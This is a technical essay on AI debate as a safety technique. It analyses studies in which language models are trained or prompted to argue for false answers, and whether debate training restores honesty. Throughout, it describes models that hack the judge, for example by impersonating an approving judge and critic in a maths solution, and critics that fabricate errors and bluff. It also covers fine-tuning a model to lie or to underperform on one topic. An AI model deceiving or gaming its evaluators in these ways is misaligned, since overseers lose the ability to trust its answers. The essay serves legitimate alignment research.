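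A developer can also use reinforcement learning, with the judge's belief in the debater's answer as the reward. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) scored human debaters this way. If the judge ended with probability *p* on a debater's answer, that debater scored log₂ *p*, which is −1 for a probability of 50% and −2 for 25%. But if the model can choose which answer to defend, this reward could make it truthful, because the truth may be easier to defend. To produce a liar, the developer needs an answer key and must reward only false answers that the judge believes, as in the training of a sneaky prover.

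| Method | What it favours | Habit of false answers | Skill at persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Nothing, since the weights stay the same | Only while the instruction is there | Whatever the model already has |
| Fine-tuning on false choices and arguments | Texts like the examples | Yes | Roughly up to the level of the examples |
| Preference training on assigned sides | The more convincing of two speeches for one answer | No direct push | Yes |
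| Reinforcement learning on believed false answers | False answers that the judge accepts | Yes | Yes, possibly including tricks that fool only that judge |

A developer could combine these methods, first fine-tuning the model to choose false answers and then rewarding it for making the judge believe them. That would probably give a harder test than fine-tuning alone.

### Assigned-side training in practice

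In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, to debate questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the parts of it that they quoted, with a mark showing whether each quotation was genuine. One debater defended the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. Each gave two speeches, and wrote each speech without seeing the other's speech from the same round.

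The researchers first fine-tuned the model on 2,574 debate speeches, most written by GPT-4-Turbo and the rest by people. They mixed in 1,716 ordinary instruction-following examples so that the model wouldn't lose that ability. They then had the model debate copies of itself. At each turn, one debater wrote two alternative speeches, which split the debate into two branches, and the judge scored every ending. Each of two rounds of training added 7,512 pairs of speeches from 1,252 questions. In half of these pairs, both speeches defended a wrong answer.

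They adapted a method called direct preference optimisation to use the judge's confidence, and not just its choice of winner. If two speeches for the same side lead to average confidences C₁ and C₂ in that side, the target probability of preferring the first is

P = σ(γ(C₁ − C₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Debate training uses γ = 7 and a KL penalty with β = 0.5. If two false speeches end with confidences of 0.6 and 0.4, the target is σ(1.4), or about 80%. Ignoring a small extra term, a model that fits this target exactly raises the odds of the better false speech over the worse one by a factor of exp(1.4/0.5), or about 16.

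The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had fine-tuned on 1,611 transcripts with human verdicts. They did not train it on speeches from their own debaters. Without fine-tuning, the judge agreed with a lone debater 72% of the time, although that debater defended the right answer only half the time.

The debaters were tested on 433 questions. The model that had only imitated speeches won 31% of its debates against the other versions saved during training, while the fully trained model won 67%. The fully trained model won 82.5% of the debates between the two. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, a small gain but very unlikely to be due to chance.

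For comparison, they trained consultants, which argue for an assigned answer with no opponent. The judge accepted the imitation-only consultant's answer 36% of the time and the fully trained consultant's answer about half the time (the paper gives both 50% and 52%), but the judge's accuracy did not rise.

The two kinds of training also taught different styles of argument. After training, the debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as before. The consultants seemed to quote less, though that trend was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in the final consultant's second speech had already appeared in its first. When an untrained GPT-4o judged the same models, the debaters' win rates had a 0.98 correlation with those from the original judge, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. A developer who trains a model to lie without an opponent may therefore get one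 that is good mainly at fooling a particular judge. If the same judge is then used for debate training, the model starts that training having already learned to hack the judge.

### Lies inside the averages

The win rates of 67% and 82.5% don't show how well the model argued for false answers. Each pair of models debated every question twice, swapping sides, and a model won the question if the judge's confidence in it averaged more than 50%. Suppose two equal debaters each get 70% when defending the true answer and 30% when defending the false one. If training raises one debater's score for the true answer to 80% and leaves its score for the false answer at 30%, its average is 55% and it wins. Getting better at arguing for either true or false answers could in principle produce the whole 82.5%.

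The judge's accuracy is more informative. The researchers measured it in debates between two copies of the same model, where the judge is wrong exactly when the false side wins. Accuracy averaged 77% across all versions of the model, so the false side won about 23% of debates. Full training reduced the false side's share of wins by about 4 points. This is mildly encouraging, but the opponent was improving too, and the false side might have won more often after training if its opponent had stayed the same.

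For consultants, the published averages allow an estimate of how often the judge believed a false answer. Let T be the judge's rate of accepting true answers and F its rate of accepting false ones. Since the consultant defends each kind half the time, its win rate is W = ½(T + F), and the judge's accuracy is A = ½(T + 1 − F). Subtracting one from the other gives

F = W − A + ½.

The judge's accuracy averaged 68% across all versions of the consultant, with no clear trend. Over training, the share of the consultant's answers that the judge believed rose from 36% to 50%. If accuracy was 68% at both points, the share of false answers it believed rose from about 18% to 32%, and the share of true answers from about 54% to 68%. These estimates are rough because each version's accuracy may have differed from the average. They suggest that training for persuasion without an opponent made the judge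 believe nearly twice as many false answers, while its accuracy hardly changed because it also believed more true ones.

### How much the truth helps

Published results allow a rough estimate of how much a liar would gain by switching to the truth. Between equal debaters, the true side wins a share A of debates, where A is the judge's accuracy, and the false side wins 1 − A. The advantage of the truth is therefore 2A − 1. The formulas for T and F give the same result for consultants. All three studies in the table used questions about stories that the judge couldn't read.

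| Study and debaters | Judge | Advantage of the truth, with an opponent | Advantage of the truth, without an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, people | People | 68 points | 48 points |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | People | 76 points | 56 points |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 52 points | 8 points |
| Arnesen and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | Fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo | 54 points | 36 points |

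The liar in the earlier three-strategy example initially stood to gain 52 points from telling the truth, so those invented numbers were not unusually pessimistic or optimistic. The table also supports using an opponent, because a model judge gave true answers hardly any advantage over false ones when it heard GPT-4-Turbo argue only one side.

The human debaters are useful evidence because they must usually have known when they were defending a false answer. They had read the stories, and the researchers had chosen questions that careful readers consistently answered correctly. Twelve of the 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, belonged to a university debating team. The judges still found the right answer in 84% of debates. Michael and colleagues found no such benefit from debate when the debaters were GPT-4, though they suggest that it may not yet have been good enough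 at arguing or deceiving.

Khan and colleagues examined whether the advantage lasts as debaters become more persuasive. They made four language models more persuasive without training their main debaters. In one method, a model wrote up to 32 versions of a speech, and the debater used the one a second model rated most convincing. In a tournament of 20 such debaters, the more persuasive ones had a larger advantage when they defended the truth. Extra persuasiveness helped consultants more when they argued for false answers than for true ones, and the judge's accuracy fell.

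Khan and colleagues explain the consultants' result by suggesting that ordinary training has made these models good at supporting right answers and poor at supporting wrong ones, so selecting for persuasion may improve their arguments for wrong answers more. Debaters assigned the wrong answer often conceded, so the researchers reworked the prompts and used the most tempting wrong answers to reduce this. Some of the measured advantage of arguing for the truth may therefore come from the models' reluctance to lie, which fine-tuning on false arguments would presumably remove. The researchers say it's unclear whether debate will work with deceptive models.

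It is also unclear whether the advantage comes from opponents exposing lies, the mechanism Irving and colleagues had in mind. Arnesen and colleagues found that the judge was just as accurate after debates with one speech per side, in which neither side could reply, as after debates with two. When the judge read consultants' speeches for both answers side by side, its accuracy was 75%, against 77% for real debates. The true side seems to have won mostly because the story contained better evidence for it. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations in a separate test, the judge's accuracy fell because debaters could lie more easily. The advantage could therefore be smaller for a question like the one about scurvy, if neither side can point to a text that the judge trusts.

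### Arguing against one's own beliefs

In all these studies, researchers decided which answers were false, but a false answer is a lie only if the debater disbelieves it. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) measured what four models believed before having them debate. They used 300 questions of opinion, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a personal trainer should claim more certifications than they have. They asked each model each question five times and took its most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped every one on which any model changed its answer, which left 145.

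GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated one another, each arguing both sides, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates. The researchers rated the debaters with the Elo system from chess, in which a higher rating means a better chance of winning. When both sides wrote at the same time, o3 had the highest rating, 110.7, and Gemini the lowest, −88.3. All four models had higher ratings when defending their beliefs than when arguing against them, and they also won more often when defending their beliefs in sessions without an opponent.

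This may overstate the advantage of sincerity, because the judge had its own beliefs. In those simultaneous debates, it chose the same side of a question in about 85% of its verdicts, whichever models were arguing, and Carro and colleagues infer that its prior beliefs played a substantial role. If the judge and the debaters agree that a trainer shouldn't lie about certifications, a debater that defends its own belief is also defending the judge's. It may then win without being more persuasive. These questions have no answer key, so the study can't show whether the judge moved towards the truth.

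In the same study, however, GPT-5-chat compared single arguments by the same model, one for that model's belief and one against it, without being told which was which. It rated the arguments against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may take more effort and produce more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, though they doubt that the comparison with people fully applies to AI. Training that scored each speech separately for quality could therefore reward a lying model for arguments that lose debates.

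### When a debater has no honest option

Arnesen and colleagues describe assigning sides as a way to engineer misalignment in their models. Assigning sides is suitable for testing the judge, because each side is equally likely to be right. But a debater assigned the wrong side can't win honestly, and training meant to produce honesty should never force a debater to lie.

One objection is that a model may treat its assigned side as a role, as a student in a debating contest does, and remain truthful when it has no assigned side. This is plausible, and would make assigned-side training less harmful than it looks. An experimenter could test it by letting the model choose its side before and after training. Arnesen and colleagues report that their debater chose the right answer 66% of the time when given the choice, but they measured this before preference training, so the figure doesn't show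 how that training affected its choices.

The rules must also allow a debater to give up a false position. Khan and colleagues treated concessions as a defect to be reduced, and Carro and colleagues' prompts forbade them. Both decisions make sense for measuring persuasion. In the liar experiment, however, a proposer that abandons vitamin D halfway through is doing what the experimenter hopes for, so its reward should be no lower than if it had lied to the end. If the critic's reward is 1 − *r*, it can gain from a true answer only when the judge makes a mistake, so an honest critic must also be able to say that it found no error. The experimenter can keep such a critic fixed or reward it for accurate assessments.

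A model that is free to choose its side may still choose the false one. Before some debates, Carro and colleagues told the debater that the judge was likely to disagree with its beliefs, and then let it pick a side. The models often switched to the side that the judge seemed to favour. Without a description of the judge, they rarely abandoned their beliefs. A proposer that expects the judge to favour vitamin D as the answer to the scurvy question may likewise choose it, even if it knows that answer is wrong.

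### Testing for lies and ignorance

Brown and colleagues kept only the questions that the original model answered correctly, but this still lets some lucky guesses through. Suppose that the model knows the answers to 60% of four-option questions and guesses the rest. On a single test, it will get a quarter of its guesses right and answer 70% of the questions correctly, so one in seven of the questions that pass will be a lucky guess. If a question must pass three times, with new wording and reordered options each time, lucky guesses fall to about one in a hundred of the questions that pass. With only two options, as in the debates about stories, they would still make up about one in thirteen. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because a model can also choose the correct option repeatedly for a bad reason.

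The story debates can't give a clean measure of how well lies do, because they mix questions the debater could answer with questions it couldn't. The debater chose the right answer 66% of the time, only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing. If it either knew the answer or guessed at random, it knew only about a third of the answers, so many of its false speeches may have been sincere mistakes or blind guesses. The false side won 17.5% of debates on questions where the debater chose correctly, against 34.3% on the rest. Some of that difference must arise because questions that are easy for the debater are also easy for the judge.

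When the experimenter repeats the direct questions after fine-tuning, the model may answer vitamin D everywhere. Its accuracy on questions not seen in training can then help show whether it is lying or has lost the fact. A model that has lost its knowledge and guesses among four options would get about 50 out of 200 right, give or take 6. A model that gets only 10 right is avoiding the correct answers, which it could hardly do so reliably without recognising them. The original model must have answered these questions correctly, because a set full of popular misconceptions would also produce scores below chance.

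Finally, the experimenter should test abilities unrelated to the false answers, such as following formatting instructions or summarising a page. A large drop would suggest that fine-tuning damaged the model in general. Arnesen and colleagues mixed instruction-following examples into their training data, which is a sensible precaution but doesn't replace this test. Questions about a supplied story have the practical advantage that fine-tuning can't erase the answer, because it is in the prompt, although fine-tuning can still make the model worse at reading.

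### Why wrong answers alone make a weak test

A model that just states wrong answers has the habit without the skill. Debate training may correct it easily, for reasons that wouldn't apply to a persuasive liar. Suppose that true answers win 80% of debates and that the model starts out giving them 1% of the time. Under the idealised natural-gradient training described earlier, the time until it is honest half the time is

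t = ln(99) / (0.80 − W_F),

where W_F is the win rate of its false answers. If it only asserts that vitamin D prevents scurvy and wins 10% of the time, t is about 7. If it argues well and wins 60%, t is about 23. If it wins 85%, honesty never catches up. These three models could give exactly the same wrong answers before training, and their scores on a multiple-choice test would be identical.

Wrong answers given without supporting arguments also leave little for an opponent to rebut. A judge that knows some nutrition will reject "vitamin D" unaided, so the model might improve just as much without an opponent. An experimenter could then credit debate with an improvement that any competent judge would have produced alone. Debate is meant to help with questions on which the judge would otherwise be fooled, so the liar has to be able to fool the judge.

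Before debate training begins, the experimenter should measure how often the liar's false answers win, both with no opponent and against the honest critic it will face. Repeating the test with a judge that wasn't used to make the liar would help show whether the liar can persuade judges in general or only the original one. If false answers rarely win even without an opponent, the experimenter needs a more persuasive liar. The same measurements would be useful for the wrong-answering model that Brown and colleagues used as the starting point for their debate training.

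## Debate training that starts from models set to answer wrongly

Two research teams have used debate to train models that started out answering wrongly. At Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues instructed a proposer model to give wrong answers and kept that instruction in place throughout training. Brown, Kirch and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give wrong answers before its first debate. Both models went back to answering correctly. It's less clear how much debate contributed, because the DeepMind model also recovered when a judge graded its answers without an opponent.

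### Ordinary debate training at DeepMind

Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems with known answers. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that could solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself. The debating model was slightly less accurate than the judge at first but soon overtook it. Both debaters could reason privately before writing, and the judge saw only what they wrote afterwards.

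The researchers compared debate with two other ways of setting the reward. In the judge-alone runs, the same judge marked the proposer's solution without a critic. In another run, an answer key supplied the reward, which gives a rough upper limit on what training with a judge could achieve. On problems kept out of training, accuracy peaked at 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the answer key. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key.

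The gain of 2.1 percentage points is small and comes from three judge-alone runs and four debate runs. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

The difference was larger after the peak. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the proposer's solutions contained passages that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

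One of the published transcripts shows how this worked. In the problem, a boss delivers nine letters in order during the day, a secretary always types the top letter on the pile, and letter 8 is finished by lunch. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would always come first after lunch, which gives 128 orders. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive later in the afternoon. The proposer's solution then included lines in which an imaginary critic found no flaws and an imaginary judge approved of the logic, and the real judge voted for it.

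In the debate runs, accuracy levelled off near its peak. Kenton and colleagues consider this more important than the higher peak, since a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. They also tested each debater against opponents from slightly earlier and later in the run. The proposer improved until about 40% of the way through the run, and the critic until about 25%. They found no clear sign of the cycling between honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues had feared.

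The judge-alone runs are an imperfect control. The researchers used a learning rate four times lower in debate training, for stability, and only half of each debate batch trained the proposer's solutions. Slower training alone could delay judge hacking, though it wouldn't obviously produce a higher peak.

A second experiment gives better evidence that the arguments themselves help. The researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to under fifty words. Its verdicts were least reliable with no critic, more reliable with a critique, and most reliable when the proposer could also reply. With that reply, the proposer was nearly as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and a critique alone.

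### When the judge's verdicts get worse

To detect judge hacking, Kenton and colleagues tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the judge's verdicts match the truth. Let TP and FN be the numbers of right solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN the numbers of wrong solutions that it accepts and rejects. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

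A value of 1 means every verdict is correct, and 0 means the verdicts give no information about which solutions are right. Unlike the reward, the coefficient falls when the judge starts accepting more wrong solutions, but it also falls when a critic persuades the judge to reject right ones. The table uses invented numbers for 100 solutions, 74 of which are right in every row.

| Situation | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Proposer's average reward | MCC |
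|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge is fairly reliable | 70 of 74 | 8 of 26 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| The proposer fools the judge | 70 of 74 | 20 of 26 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| The critic fools the judge | 50 of 74 | 8 of 26 | 0.58 | 0.33 |

Only in the second row has the proposer become better at lying. In the third row, the coefficient has fallen by half, but the proposer's false answers are no more convincing than before. So a drop in the coefficient during the liar experiment wouldn't show that the proposer had become a better liar. To tell, the experimenter would need to see the two acceptance rates separately.

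### A proposer with instructions to deceive

In the runs closest to the liar experiment, Kenton and colleagues gave the proposer detailed instructions for deceiving the judge. They told the proposer to first solve the problem correctly in its private reasoning, then plan a single subtle error, such as a wrong sign, and check that the error changed the final answer. It was then to write up the solution as if it were sincere. The critic received its usual prompt.

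At first the proposer complied, often clumsily. In one problem from 5% of the way through training, the task was to find the smallest whole number *n* such that *n* and its square root, cube root and so on up to its eighth root are eight different numbers after rounding down. The proposer worked through five cases, found no solution in any of them, and answered 1,024 anyway. The judge had no critique to read, but eventually worked out that the seventh and eighth roots of 1,024 both round down to 2, and rejected the answer. (The correct answer is 4,096.) Elsewhere the proposer revealed outright that it was meant to answer wrongly, with lines such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer".

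Accuracy started much lower than in the ordinary runs but climbed to a similar peak. The researchers report these results as curves and don't give exact figures for the peaks. Late in training, they could no longer tell the proposer's behaviour from that of a proposer with ordinary instructions. Their explanation is that the proposer could win more easily by solving the problem correctly than by getting an error past the judge.

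The proposer also stopped answering wrongly in the judge-alone runs, so it didn't need a critic to recover. With the weakened judge and no critic, it spent about 20% of training learning to disregard the instruction to lie, then began to hack the judge, using tricks that the judge rewarded. The hacking developed more slowly than in the ordinary run with the same judge. The researchers suggest that the reward was already high by then, which left less to gain from tricks. The critic mattered more at this later stage, because the judge's verdicts stayed more reliable with one.

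For the liar experiment, this separates two effects that a single accuracy figure would combine. Reward from any reasonably competent judge may be enough to end crude lying, and debate may then help stop the model from learning better lies.

The instructions also made recovery easy. A proposer that followed them had already worked out the right answer in private, so to recover it only had to copy that answer into its solution. The reward therefore had to train the model to ignore a few sentences in its prompt, a much smaller change than unlearning a habit of its own.

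### A critic with instructions to mislead

In another set of runs with the weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues told both debaters to mislead. The critic was bad at this early on, and often overlooked obvious errors or conceded to solutions with plainly flawed mathematics. Later it fabricated arithmetic errors and bluffed frequently. The judge accepted its claims, and training did not correct this behaviour.

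The reward explains why training removed the proposer's deception but not the critic's. Suppose a correct solution would get six of the judge's eight votes. If the critic invents an error and two of those votes change, its reward rises from 0.25 to 0.5. Following the instruction to invent flaws in correct solutions therefore raised the critic's reward whenever the judge was gullible. Following the instruction to plant an error lowered the proposer's reward, because the judge often noticed. If the judge had missed the planted errors, the reward would not have discouraged them either.

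Kenton and colleagues summarise their result by saying that debate training overrode prompted misalignment. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that training overrode the instructions that made the debater lose votes.

Even so, the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same with the misleading critic as in debates where neither side was told to mislead. This is encouraging because it suggests that a proposer can become accurate without an honest opponent. But the weakened judge's verdicts were less reliable. The critic's instructions also don't fully explain its inventions, since critics with ordinary prompts, facing the same judge, made up quotations and accused the proposer of misreading the question.

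Instructions to be honest also lost their effect during training. The default prompt in the main experiment called the critic an "Honest Broker", told it that its first duty was to the truth, and asked it to confirm solutions that were right. Another prompt asked only for the strongest evidence against the solution. Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did. Both prompts led to the same nitpicking, because confirming a right solution still lost the critic votes. An experimenter therefore can't get an honest opponent for the liar by asking for honesty while rewarding the critic for winning.

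### Word limits and the supply of honest critics

The proposer's recovery also depended on a limit on the critic. In preliminary runs without one, critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards length. In a blog post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues write that accuracy collapsed as a result. They point out that the critic has an advantage apart from length, because it can adapt its attack to the proposer's solution, while the proposer must write a solution that can withstand any attack.

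If the critic beats true and false answers alike, every answer's win rate is close to zero, so training barely pushes a model fine-tuned to lie towards any answer, including the true one.

Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and applied a penalty that grew with the number of words over the limit. At 150 words the critic used more bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debate, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable. The researchers think that judge hacking is the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players in a way like this. However, a truthful critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error. In the liar experiment that could favour the proposer, which has no word limit.

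Two smaller experiments suggest that a good honest critic would be hard to supply. In preliminary runs where the critic stayed fixed while the proposer trained, results were similar to those with the judge alone, or worse, and Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. They had the same disappointing result when they allowed draws. These critics faced an ordinary proposer, so the results may not carry over to a liar, but an existing truthful model used as a fixed critic might well fall behind as the liar's arguments improve.

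The other approach is to train the critic with an answer key, which the liar experiment needs anyway. The researchers tried this with the proposer held fixed. When they rewarded the critic for its own verdict on each solution, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They don't know whether the judge changed its verdict too rarely or was too erratic to give a clear reward. A critic may correctly identify an answer as false and still fail to convince the judge, and training would then reward the liar for that answer.

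### A model fine-tuned to answer wrongly

Brown and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, to answer wrongly, rather than prompting it to do so. It learned to reason convincingly to a wrong answer on questions from every subject in MMLU, without revealing that it meant to be wrong. They then trained it for 256 steps of 128 debates each, or 32,768 debates in total.

In each debate, the proposer states an answer and defends it. The critic attacks that answer and gives its own. In any later rounds, both debaters read the debate so far, reason again and give a new statement of their answers. They may change their answers or agree with each other. The debate is zero-sum, and the judge stays fixed during training. The judge is either a simple check against the answer key or another Qwen3 model.

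The training algorithm compares each debater's reward with a running average for its role and reinforces outputs that score above it. A rare success can score well above this average even if every other answer to that question failed. Under GRPO, by contrast, the model learns nothing from a group of answers that all score the same.

Without further instructions, the model recovered quickly. Its accuracy on new questions rose towards that of the original Qwen3 model, which had not been fine-tuned on wrong answers. Brown and colleagues repeated the training with three different shares of health questions: the natural share of about 14%, an even split between health and everything else, and none. They ran each mix six times, and recovery was about the same in all three. When they added an instruction to underperform on one topic, gains on other topics largely stopped carrying over to that topic.

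The runs without health questions are especially informative because a model can't learn which drug treats a condition, or which vitamin prevents scurvy, by debating history and physics. If its answers on health improve anyway, it must have kept most of that knowledge through the fine-tuning. Such an improvement is better evidence that the original wrong answers were lies than accuracy on the subjects it debated would be. It is also the best evidence so far that debate training can make a model use knowledge it had been withholding.

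The same result shows that the model's habit of answering wrongly was uniform across subjects. The researchers had fine-tuned it to be wrong about everything, so a single change, roughly from wrong answers to right ones, could correct it on every subject at once. A model that lied about medicine but told the truth about history would have two separate habits, and debates about history would not train it to change its answers about medicine. A model that lies about everything is therefore a convenient test case, but it is probably easier to correct than one that lies only about some subjects.

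Transfer between subjects could also help a model lie. Kenton and colleagues found that training with rewards from a judge carried over to new problems better than training with rewards from an answer key. The difference was clearer when they trained on a fifth of the data. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be much the same across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific to each question. If a lying model learned that confident references to clinical trials impressed the judge, it could use them to defend any false answer in a medical debate.

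### How rare the right answers were

How quickly the model recovers depends partly on how often it still gave right answers after fine-tuning. Brown and colleagues describe its accuracy before debate training as near chance, which is 25% on questions with four options, so it wasn't reliably avoiding the right answers. It may have gone back to answering truthfully on many questions, or it may have learned to argue for options with little regard for whether they were true.

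In either case, training had plenty of right answers to reinforce. Under the idealised natural-gradient model, the time until half of the answers are right is ln((1 − *q*)/*q*) divided by the difference in win rates, where *q* is the starting share of right answers. The logarithm is 1.1 for a model that starts out right 25% of the time and 4.6 for one that starts out right 1% of the time. Even with the same difference in win rates, the liar in the three-strategy example would therefore need about four times as long as this model.

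The starting share matters even more in self-play, because both debaters are copies of the same model. Suppose for simplicity that each debater is right 25% of the time, independently of the other. Exactly one debater is right in 2 × 0.25 × 0.75, or 37.5%, of debates, which is 48 in each batch of 128. In those debates, a good judge rewards the right answer over a wrong one. If each debater were right only 1% of the time, a batch would have two or three such debates. In nearly all the others, both debaters would be wrong, and a judge that had to pick a winner would reward the more convincing wrong answer.

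Real debaters aren't independent, because the critic sees the proposer's answer before giving its own. But the calculation suggests that self-play between thorough liars could improve their lies for a long time, with few opportunities to reward the truth. The published runs started far from that situation.

Brown and colleagues report that the choice of judge made little difference to recovery in the self-play experiments. That would make sense if even the smaller judges could recognise most wrong MMLU answers without help. The fine-tuned model's reasoning may have looked convincing without often persuading the judges. They also average the results for these runs over three judges and two debate lengths, so the curves don't isolate the effect of the opponent's arguments.

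### Accuracy, honesty and the missing opponent

Both teams measured how often the proposer was right, but the liar experiment also requires measuring how often the judge accepts false answers, because a rise in accuracy could hide an improvement in lying. Suppose a model starts with 75% false answers and the judge accepts a fifth of them, so false answers win 15% of all debates. After training, only 20% of its answers are false, but the judge accepts three-fifths of those, so false answers win 12% of all debates, nearly as many as before. The model's accuracy has risen from 25% to 80%, yet the judge is three times as likely to believe any given lie. Neither team reports how often the judge accepted false answers at the start and end of these runs.

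It's also unclear how the models would behave outside the debate. Kenton and colleagues score the proposer's first solution, which is the part a developer would keep, but they check only whether its final answer is correct, and a solution can reach the right number by faulty or misleading reasoning. Brown and colleagues score the final answers in each debate. In a debate with several rounds, the proposer could lie at first, switch once the critic exposed the lie, and still be scored as correct. A user who asks a single question would get the first answer. The fine-tuning, debates and test in that experiment also all used MMLU questions, so the model might have learned to answer truthfully on multiple-choice tests while still lying elsewhere.

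The largest difference is that the self-play experiment had no honest opponent, because the critic shared the proposer's weights and therefore its habit of answering wrongly. In DeepMind's experiment, only the prompt made the proposer answer wrongly, so a critic with the ordinary prompt started out close to an honest opponent, though training on the reward then led it to nitpick.

It is plausible that an honest opponent would only improve the results, particularly on questions where the judge is easily fooled. If a model recovers while debating a copy of itself that also lies, it should recover faster against a critic that always gives the right answer. The judge would also see the right answer in every debate, even when the lying model never mentions it.

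But shared weights may have helped the model recover. The critic and proposer were the same network, so every time the critic won by giving the right answer, the update also changed the proposer. The model could learn as the critic that telling the truth wins, and then do the same as the proposer. With a separate opponent, the liar can't learn this way and has to discover the right answer in its own role. If an honest critic also beats nearly all its lies from the start, those lies earn nearly the same reward, and training may have little to learn from until the liar happens to tell the truth.

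The follow-up work the two teams describe is unlikely to settle the matter. Kenton and colleagues plan to study tasks without clear right answers and to reduce judge hacking by critics. Their paper also mentions deception as a direction for later research. Brown and colleagues plan to extend their separate experiment on critics trained to let lies pass. Their self-play set-up could still include the missing opponent with one main change. The critic would use the original Qwen3 model's weights, and only the proposer would start from the wrong-answering version.

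## When the opponent or the judge is unreliable

An honest critic can correct a liar only if it notices the lies and the judge acts on its objections. Suppose that the critic objects to a false answer with probability *b* and to a true one with probability *a*. If the judge always sides with the critic, true answers win a share 1 − *a* of debates and false ones win 1 − *b*. The advantage of the truth is then

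W_T − W_F = (1 − *a*) − (1 − *b*) = *b* − *a*.

A perfect critic objects to every lie and to no true answer, which gives true answers an advantage of 100 points. A critic that misses lies lowers *b*, and one that invents faults raises *a*. Both errors weaken the push towards honesty, and if *a* exceeds *b*, training favours lying.

### A critic that misses lies about one subject

Brown and colleagues tested how hard it is to repair a critic with a blind spot. In their one-round debates, a frozen liar answers MMLU questions, lying on a random half. The critic, Meta's small open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, agrees or disagrees with each answer. The researchers first trained the critic to accept whatever the liar said about health. They prompted it to be uncritical of health claims, then fine-tuned it on its own responses, with the prompt removed. It remained a capable critic on other subjects.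 They then trained it with reinforcement learning.

The judge in most runs was a simple program with an answer key and one adjustable flaw. When a critic agreed with a false health answer, the program penalised the critic only with probability *c*.

| Liar's answer | Critic's verdict | Reward on health questions | Reward on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Agrees | 1 | 1 |
| True | Disagrees | 0 | 0 |
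| False | Disagrees | 1 | 1 |
| False | Agrees | 0 with probability *c*, otherwise 1 | 0 |

The researchers tried *c* = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0. Agreeing with a false health answer earns 0 × *c* + 1 × (1 − *c*), or 1 − *c* on average, while disagreeing always earns 1. The correct verdict therefore earns the most under every judge, but sometimes only slightly more. With *c* = 0.1, a critic that agrees with every health answer earns 1 on the true half and 0.9 on the false half, which averages 0.95. Disagreeing with every answer averages only 0.5, so a critic can't succeed by disagreeing without assessing the answers.

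Let *d* be the probability that the critic disagrees with a false health answer. Its average reward on such answers is *d* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *c*), or 1 − *c* + *cd*, and the gradient of that reward with respect to the logit for disagreeing is *c* × *d*(1 − *d*). Training therefore corrects the critic more slowly when it rarely disagrees (small *d*) or when the judge is lenient (small *c*), and the two effects multiply.

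At the start of debate training, the fine-tuned critic detected 8% of false health answers. The model had detected 56% before it was fine-tuned to lie. Even that is a poor result, because the researchers used only questions that it could answer correctly when asked directly. An ordinary model may correctly answer that scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C and still agree with a confident claim that it comes from a lack of vitamin D. So an experimenter can't assume that an existing truthful model will make a good honest opponent.

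With a perfect judge, the fine-tuned critic's detection rate rose from 58% to 64% to 74% over the last three measurements and was still climbing when training stopped after 6,380 steps. A control run that gave the original model the same training had levelled off near 90% long before then. Each measurement during training used only about 54 false health answers, so the 74% figure is uncertain by roughly 12 points either way. The gap between the fine-tuned critic and the control widened steadily as the judge became more lenient.

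It isn't clear why leniency had this effect. A lower *c* makes the average penalty smaller, but it also makes the reward noisier, because the critic sometimes gets 1 and sometimes 0 for the same mistake. The reward's variance is *c*(1 − *c*), which is highest at 0.5. Brown and colleagues didn't test a judge that always gives exactly 1 − *c* for agreeing with a lie, which would have separated the two effects. They think the smaller penalty was probably the main cause, since noise alone should, in theory, mainly affect the speed of learning. In follow-up work, they removed the noise by using a judge that never penalises a fixed set of cases, and this also delayed recovery.

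Real judges may be worse than these programs. The researchers also trained the critic with two language models as judges, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.3-70B, and measured how often each caught false health answers. The critic recovered slightly less than it had with a program of the same strength. This may be because a language model keeps making the same mistakes on the same questions, so the critic never gets a penalty on those questions, but the researchers didn't test this.

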